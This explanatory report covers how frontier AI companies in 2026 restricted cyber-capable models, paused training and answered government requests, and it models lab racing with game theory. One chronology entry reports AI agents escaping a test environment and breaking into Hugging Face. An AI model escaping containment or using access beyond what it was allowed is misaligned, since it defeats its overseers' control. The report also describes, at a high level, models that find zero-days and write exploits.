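# Informal coordination among AI companies to slow frontier models and steer them toward defensive and government-supervised uses

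## What the companies are restraining, and what counts as coordination

Frontier developers, also called labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. During 2026, several of them began to hold back their strongest models. They gave some of these first to people who defend computer systems, let the US government examine others before release, and publicly called for slower progress across the industry. No contract or law required most of these steps. The companies are rivals, so an outsider often cannot tell whether they acted together or only at the same time.

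Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. These three companies, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, according to its director's testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). His list does not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. The Chinese companies matter because several of them publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and a company cannot take back such a model after releasing it.

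### Development, deployment and access

A developer can slow development by training its next model later or with less computing power, so that capability rises more slowly. It can also delay deployment, making customers wait for a model that already exists, or restrict release, giving a model to chosen users but not to the public. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the first users were launch partners including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, plus over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

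Delaying a release has different effects from slowing development. A company that delays a release still has the model, and its staff can use it to build the next one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports Anthropic's disclosure in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. A further step, known as recursive self-improvement, is for AI systems to do the research that produces their more capable successors. A lab could therefore keep every new model from the public and still speed up development. Slowing development, however, gives no protection against models that already exist.

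OpenAI combined two of these restraints in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at that level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by expanding its pre-release tests, slowing work on Astra and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. Later that month, the company told reporters that it had paused training for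 two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety.

OpenAI described the pause as "pacing", which usually means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without halting development. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs had popularized the term in July with a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A company gives up much less by signing such a request than by promising to slow down, and less by promising than by actually pausing.

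### Why one skill serves attack and defence

Most of the restricted releases of 2026 concern cybersecurity. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against conflating the ability to find vulnerabilities with the ability to develop exploits.

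Defenders and attackers both need to find vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. If it found one, it wrote a bug report with steps to reproduce the fault and a proof-of-concept exploit. One run found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The maintainers could use that report to write a patch, but an attacker could also use it to take down servers.

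Exploit development is useful to defenders as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and worth fixing first. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, try to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They had not trained it for this skill, which came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same gains made the model better at patching flaws.

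A developer therefore has no simple way to release a model's defensive abilities without its offensive ones. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, but a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. The developer can, however, choose who uses the model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) is based on the idea that risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model, so OpenAI verifies identities and gives confirmed defenders a version that refuses less. Both companies hope for a defender head start, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers lack.

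### Four explanations for similar restraint

Two rivals might hold back similar models for any of at least four reasons, which differ in what each company knows about the other and expects of it.

Explicit agreement is a commitment that companies make to one another, written or spoken. Evidence of it could be a contract, an exchange of messages or a witness's account that shows what each company undertook to do and for how long. Contact alone shows only that the companies had the opportunity to agree. Meserole testified that all members of the Frontier Model Forum have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That is an explicit agreement among competitors, but he described no obligation to delay a model. "Pacing the Frontier" does not create one either. Staff of rival labs signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,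 said that the company helped shape its wording, but the signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

Under tacit coordination, each company restrains itself because it expects the others to do the same, without any agreement. There may be no messages to find, so the evidence has to come from conduct. The strongest sign is restraint that depends on what rivals do. A company promises to wait as long as its rivals wait, matches a rival's restraint soon after it begins, and drops its own when another company does. Another sign is acting against short-term interest, such as withholding a finished model that customers would pay for. This makes more commercial sense if the company expects its rivals to withhold theirs, but it is weak evidence on its own because the company might also fear lawsuits or be concerned about harm. Companies can also signal to each other through public promises.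 In September, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators employee-like access, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called its own commitment unilateral, so he had not made it conditional on what rivals did.

Parallel conduct is similar behaviour by rivals that may result from a common cause rather than coordination. In cybersecurity, one common cause is that the leading models improve at much the same pace. Meserole cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. At the start of 2026, the leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all scored around 80%, and Mythos later reached 93%. Companies this close together will tend to meet the same danger within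 months of one another, and they may also hold the same view of how to respond. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), which proposes that labs coordinate pauses based on dangerous-capability tests, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Evidence for a common cause is that each company had its own reason to act, such as a test result that predates the rival's announcement or a policy published long before it that prescribed the step. Timing can help identify such cases. OpenAI began its access programme for defenders in February, two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing, so it did not take the idea from that launch. But it expanded the programme on 14 April, a week after the launch, and the dates alone cannot establish whether Anthropic's move led OpenAI to expand sooner.

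Government pressure is the easiest kind to trace, because officials issue orders and companies tend to explain why they complied. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an export-control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but objected to the reasoning behind the directive. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirms that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The directive is enough to explain the withdrawal without any coordination among companies.

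A request is harder to classify than an order. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it did so at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official later denied having cleared the wider release, saying OpenAI needed no permission. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports the official's position. It provides for voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days before developers plan to release them to other trusted partners, and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. Still, the government had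 just forced a competitor's best models off the market, which probably made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse. The wider release also followed within days of officials dropping their objection, which fits government pressure.

These explanations can mix. An official who speaks to several labs in one week gives them all the same reason to act, and may also let each learn what the others intend. Rivals can also converge in public. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, each set out a plan for regulating frontier models within five weeks in June and July. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found the three plans remarkably similar on outside testing, but they differed on who should have final authority. Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block releases, Hassabis an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman an international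 forum led by the United States. If the three had worked from an agreed text, they would probably not have differed on so central a point, so a shared view of the problem is the likelier explanation.

### Two labs and one week: an invented case

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have each finished a model that can write working exploits. On Monday, Alder announces that it will delay its model by six weeks. On Thursday, Birch also announces a six-week delay. Neither company mentions the other.

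The matching timing is unlikely to be pure chance. If each lab delayed one model a year, in a week picked at random, the two delays would fall in the same week about once in 52 years. But all four explanations predict close timing, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The identical length is more useful, because a common danger explains why both labs wait better than it explains why both settle on six weeks, unless the number came from outside the labs.

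An investigator would want to know what Birch would have done if Alder had launched on time. If a test report from the previous Friday showed that Birch's model had crossed a threshold at which its published policy requires a six-week delay, Birch would have waited anyway, and the two labs were acting in parallel. If Birch had instead finished its tests a month earlier and still had the launch on its calendar on Monday morning, Alder's announcement changed Birch's mind. This could be tacit coordination, but Birch might also have concluded that Alder had seen a danger Birch had missed. An internal memo with the words "we hold for as long as Alder holds" would make tacit coordination more likely.

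If Alder's chief executive sent Birch a message on Sunday proposing a six-week delay and Birch accepted, the labs have an explicit agreement, even though nobody signed anything. If a ministry wrote to both labs asking for the delay, that points to government pressure. If the ministry wrote only to Alder and Birch followed voluntarily, the request explains Alder's delay, but Birch's still needs an explanation.

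Later conduct can help explain the labs' restraint. Suppose a third lab releases a comparable model in week three. If Alder and Birch both launch the next day with their safeguards unfinished, their restraint depended on what rivals did. If they wait until software makers have patched the flaws, concern about the flaws is the better explanation. An investigator who has just the two announcements should record only parallel conduct of unknown cause.

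### Chronology, April to November 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing participants.
- 14 April: OpenAI expands its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders.
- 7 May: OpenAI starts a limited preview of a successor, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to frontier models before release.
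- 2 June: Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
- 4 June: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, Axios reports.
- 12 June: Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a government directive; access returns some weeks later.
- 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.
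- 9 July: OpenAI begins the wider release of GPT-5.6, on the day given by Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.
- 14 July: Hassabis proposes an industry-funded standards body for frontier models.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- 28 July: Employees of rival labs publish "Pacing the Frontier".
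- 7 August: OpenAI reports that it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.
- 18 August: OpenAI discloses its two-week training pause, Fortune reports.
- 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level.
- Mid-September: Amodei, Altman and Musk say that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News.
- 23 November: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is reported to want industry-wide limits measured by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.
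- 30 November: Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman urge labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, reports Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

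## Why restraint is hard for competing companies

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and builds a formal model of why agreement is hard. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" gave a similar reason for turning to Washington. According to Axios, they acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

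Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each participant expects to do better by not cooperating.

### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose in a given period whether to restrain themselves or race. The payoffs below are invented and stand for profit, market position and whatever else a company values. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

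| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from racing alone (5), R for the payoff when both restrain (3), P for the payoff when both race (1) and S for the payoff from restraining alone (0). If company B restrains, company A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

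Both companies can sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still race, so the statements of Hassabis and Amodei are consistent with their companies' later actions. A promise of restraint does not help unless a company would lose something by breaking it.

### Repetition, and the time it takes to notice

Labs train one model after another, so a company that races today must consider what its rivals will do next year. Suppose two companies each restrain themselves as long as the other does, but race forever once they find the other racing. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company puts on the next period's payoff compared with this period's. Let k be the number of periods a company can race before its rival notices and responds.

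Restraint forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A company that defects earns T for k periods and P from then on, which adds up to [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint is worth at least as much when

R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, or, rearranged, d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

T − R is what the defector gains in each period before its rival responds, and T − P is how much its payoff falls once the rival responds. With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5.

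Labs may also expect the race to end. Suppose d is 0.95 and each period has a 10% chance that one company wins for good, after which neither can gain from restraint. The effective weight on the next period is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855.

| Periods before the rival responds (k) | Lowest d at which restraint pays | 0.855^k (needs to be at least 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
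| 6 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

With an effective weight of 0.855 on each following period, permanent restraint is worth 20.7 to a company. Defection is worth 17.2 if the rival takes three periods to respond and 23.7 if it takes six. Restraint is the better choice when the lag is four periods or less, and defection is better from five periods on. Without the 10% chance of a final winner, restraint would still be better with a lag of 13 periods.

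*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a similar race between two countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks. In the model, AGI can arrive in any round and ends the game when it does. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, provided that restraint brings greater benefits in the meantime. The paper also restates an older result that cooperation breaks down in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Neither player has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A lab that expects recursive self-improvement within two years is closer to that situation than one that expects decades of competition.

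The condition also depends on how much a company gives up. Because a lab can still use a model internally when it withholds it from release, breaking a restraint on release may gain it much less than breaking a restraint on training. If T is 3.5 instead of 5, the right-hand side falls to 0.2, and restraint holds with a lag of ten periods even at 0.855. Rivals can also see a public launch much more easily than a training run. This may partly explain why restricted releases were more common in 2026 than pauses in training.

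### More companies, unequal positions and secrecy

With more than two companies, the condition has to hold for each of them, so the least patient lab can end restraint for everyone. This includes labs outside any understanding among American companies, such as Chinese developers of open-weight models. Racing alone may also bring a larger payoff when more rivals hold back. If T rises to 9, the right-hand side becomes 0.75, and at 0.855 restraint survives a lag of at most one period.

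*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which n teams compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

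If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety where that exceeds 1. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to safety, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on safety. Adding teams raises the risk when no team knows any capabilities, but it lowers the risk when each team knows only its own and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

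In most later models, more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that if extra labs add no danger of their own, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. If they do add danger, each lab may slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

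Gan also estimates what one lab can achieve alone. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if three labs race, and 69 months if they all follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down partially, and the risk falls much less than if all three followed it. These figures depend on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan presents them as illustrations, and they can't be used to predict how long a real slowdown would last.

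Unequal positions make restraint harder for both leaders and followers. A leader may expect to do fairly well in an open race, and if its P is 2.5 instead of 1, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.8. A follower may think restraint would keep it in second place, and if its R is 2 instead of 3, the right-hand side is 0.75. At 0.855, neither company would tolerate a lag of more than one period.

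*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on followers. Participants in its simulated race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, as the repeated game assumes. A laboratory game leaves out boards, investors and regulators, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

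Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Risk arises whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what is safe. In the cooperative outcome they construct, the lagging firm keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader at some point waits for it. If safety is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. An agreement to pace the frontier might therefore require the leading lab to give up its lead, which it would keep if every lab froze its position.

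Secrecy lengthens the delay before a firm can see and respond to what its rivals are doing. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its two-week training pause only afterwards. A rival that could not see the pause could not match it, and it would have been equally unable to see a burst of extra training. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A firm that speeds up can use that time to build a lead that its rival can never close. Fudenberg and Koh find that when only the threat of a renewed race holds the firms back, the slowdown collapses if the delay is too long. They suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, could shorten the delay.

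Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about openness. In the two-team example above, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. The results differ mainly because these teams choose only once, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how hard they have to compete, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond. Openness about capabilities therefore supports restraint only if the labs already expect restraint from one another. Otherwise, a lab that learns its rival is close behind has a new reason to hurry.

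### Is it a prisoner's dilemma at all?

The table leaves out accidents. Suppose that racing by one or both companies creates a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of 3 for each. Racing alone now yields 2 instead of 5, racing together yields −2, and restraining alone yields −3. Mutual restraint still yields 3, so neither company wants to race if the other holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. If each company thinks the other is more likely than not to restrain itself, both will hold back.

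Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument about states, calling the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma and concluding that cooperation is achievable. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds the shared loss from haste, and a coordination game if it is smaller. Here A is the value of arriving first, B is the value of arriving second, and x is the chance that a cautious country still beats a hasty one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

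According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post says Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more. One reader objected that a person who expects advanced AI to save them from ageing and death might value winning far more than this calculation assumes.

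The objection is sound, but it does not make restraint likely. In a stag hunt, racing is still the best response to a rival who races, with a payoff of −2 rather than −3 in the example above. The companies also need to agree about the danger. Suppose that A puts the expected loss from an accident at 3 and B puts it at 1. B then expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone and 3 from restraining, so B races. A knows this and races too, despite its own estimate, so one sceptical company is enough to make both race.

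Each lab can still ignore part of the harm from a disaster that would hurt them all. In Gan's model, a lab bears only its own share of the danger it adds but keeps the full commercial benefit of arriving sooner. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market is large enough, firms race towards AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers the range between the two games. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by abandoning it alone) and constant racing is not. In between, both pacing and constant racing are equilibria. In one numerical example from this middle range, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races too. This small difference is enough to keep both firms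 racing, even though each would prefer that they both slow down.

*Racing to Ruin* adds that firms in this position may each wait for the other to go first. The paper assumes that a firm that stops development cannot restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long, two firms that would both prefer to stop together can race until disaster. They do stop if the delay is short, but later than they should, because each wants proof that the other has stopped before it stops too.

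Companies can also have commercial reasons for caution, because a late entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait in order to learn from a rival's experiment. Such waiting requires another firm to go first, so it cannot hold back a whole industry. It also delays only deployment, not development.

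### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

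No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter and did not say it was the reason. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt can both explain this outcome, so the episode does not show which game the labs were playing. Many of the conditions for restraint were missing. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have preserved OpenAI's lead, which made it unattractive to Google. The letter proposed a verified pause, but no organisation had the access needed to verify one. No lab publicly offered to stop if the others did. A simpler explanation is that the labs may not have thought models slightly stronger than GPT-4 were dangerous enough to justify stopping.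 In that case they did not prefer a joint pause to a race, and neither game describes their situation.

### Changing the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask what would make cooperation rational for AI companies. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, which companies can do while still competing on everything else. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, that several companies are in close competition, and that no leader is entrenched. To study a bad case, they also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this is true.

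Other industries also reward speed, but most do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make it expensive for companies to sell unsafe products. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge a model's safety, developers themselves have trouble measuring it, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

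Five factors favour cooperation. One is trust, the probability p that a company assigns to its rival's cooperation. The others are a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P in the payoff table. In a single round, a company should cooperate if pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. With the original numbers, no amount of trust is enough, because racing has the higher payoff even when p is 1. If liability or regulation cuts T from 5 to 2, cooperation has the higher expected payoff whenever p is above 0.5. When the game repeats, a smaller cut also helps. Cutting T to 4 lowers the threshold for restraint to one third, so restraint holds at a discount factor of 0.855 even with the six-period lag that previously made it fail.

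Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their two-way choice is too simple. Real companies cooperate to varying degrees, and a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to. Rivals may also disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. Under a grim trigger, one mistaken judgment that a rival had cheated would end restraint for good, so some forgiveness is useful, although it also reduces the penalty for cheating.

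In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts staff, and sometimes customers and good press, which pushes its rivals to adopt the practice too. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

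In the table, this amounts to a transfer from a company that races to a rival that restrains itself. If the transfer is worth 1.5, a company that restrains itself alone gets 1.5, and one that races alone gets 3.5. A company then does better to hold back if its rival races, getting 1.5 instead of 1, but still does better to race if its rival holds back, getting 3.5 instead of 3. The likely result is that one company restrains itself and the other races. Only a transfer of more than 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

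Whether reputation is worth that much probably depends on the practice. Amodei's evidence here is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an interest in the argument because it is part of his case for founding Anthropic. The argument is plausible for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, such as publishing safety research. Slowing down costs far more, and job candidates cannot easily observe it. Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In the same essay, he asks for legislation to pace frontier development, which could reduce what every company it covers gains from racing.

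## Giving the strongest cyber models to defenders first

Three developers built standing programmes for restricted release in 2026, and OpenAI was first. On 5 February it began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, its strongest cybersecurity model at the time. Automated monitoring for suspicious activity by the model's users could also hinder legitimate security work. According to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the pilot reduced these obstacles for people who proved their identity and let selected teams request more permissive models. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defenders.

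On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the participants in Project Glasswing and announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It listed twelve launch partners: itself, seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. The other partners and more than 40 further organisations could use up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

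A week later, OpenAI restricted access only to GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a variant of GPT‑5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI began with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its ordinary customers could still use GPT‑5.4, whereas Anthropic's could not use Mythos at all.

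| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 February | 7 April | 21 July |
| First model | GPT‑5.3‑Codex | Claude Mythos Preview | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber |
| First recipients | Verified individuals; organisations by invitation | About 50 chosen organisations | Governments and trusted partners |
| Later scale | Planned in April for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | About 200 organisations in June | More than 650 partners in September |
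| Current programme | Daybreak Blue and Red | Cyber Verification Program, in three tiers | Fairwind |
| Open to individuals? | Yes, lower tier only | Yes, lowest tier only | No, organisations only |

Google received a rival's restricted model months before it restricted one of its own. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which is built on the company's cheaper Flash line and available through CodeMender, a tool that finds and patches flaws. In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program and a successor model. Google's approach is closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's, because Google restricts a specialised variant and keeps its mainline models on sale.

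Meta released its models more openly. It unveiled Muse Spark on 8 April, the day after Glasswing (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) covers cybersecurity among other risks and ends with a decision to release that version in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. In August Meta released a beta coding agent. Meta's benchmark scores for the agent were comparable to those of Anthropic's Opus 5, according to The Stack's *Meta releases first coding agent, reports first agentic hack*. Anthropic's strongest cyber model was then Mythos 5, so these releases do not show that Meta had a comparable model and chose not to restrict it. It is also unclear whether SpaceXAI has restricted a model in this way. Neither company was among Glasswing's named launch partners.

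### From a test result to a wider release

Companies restrict a release because of what they find internally. Anthropic's staff spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to search for flaws and found thousands of zero-days, some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI uses the levels in its Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT‑5.4 "High" for cyber capability, which is below "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed Astra because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests, and instead gave defenders GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which is rated High like GPT‑5.4. While Astra was delayed, nobody outside OpenAI had it, so defenders do not always get the strongest model first.

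The company then chooses who gets access. When it expanded Glasswing in June, Anthropic picked organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They included power, water and healthcare companies, and many vendors whose code other organisations depend on. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI preferred to take applications and verify applicants' identities. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) found that Google had published no selection criteria two days after its July announcement. By September, Google had named governments, critical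 infrastructure operators and core technology platforms as its priorities.

Applicants then go through identity checks. OpenAI has individuals submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes similar checks for individuals, who may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. Google looks into an organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct.

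Offensive work is subject to stricter checks. Penetration testers look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission, and an in-house team that does this is often called a red team. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, such a team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

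The tier determines what an approved user may do. Anthropic's Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming suspected flaws. Red Team Access adds exploit development, for up to 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for this tier. All tiers ban extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

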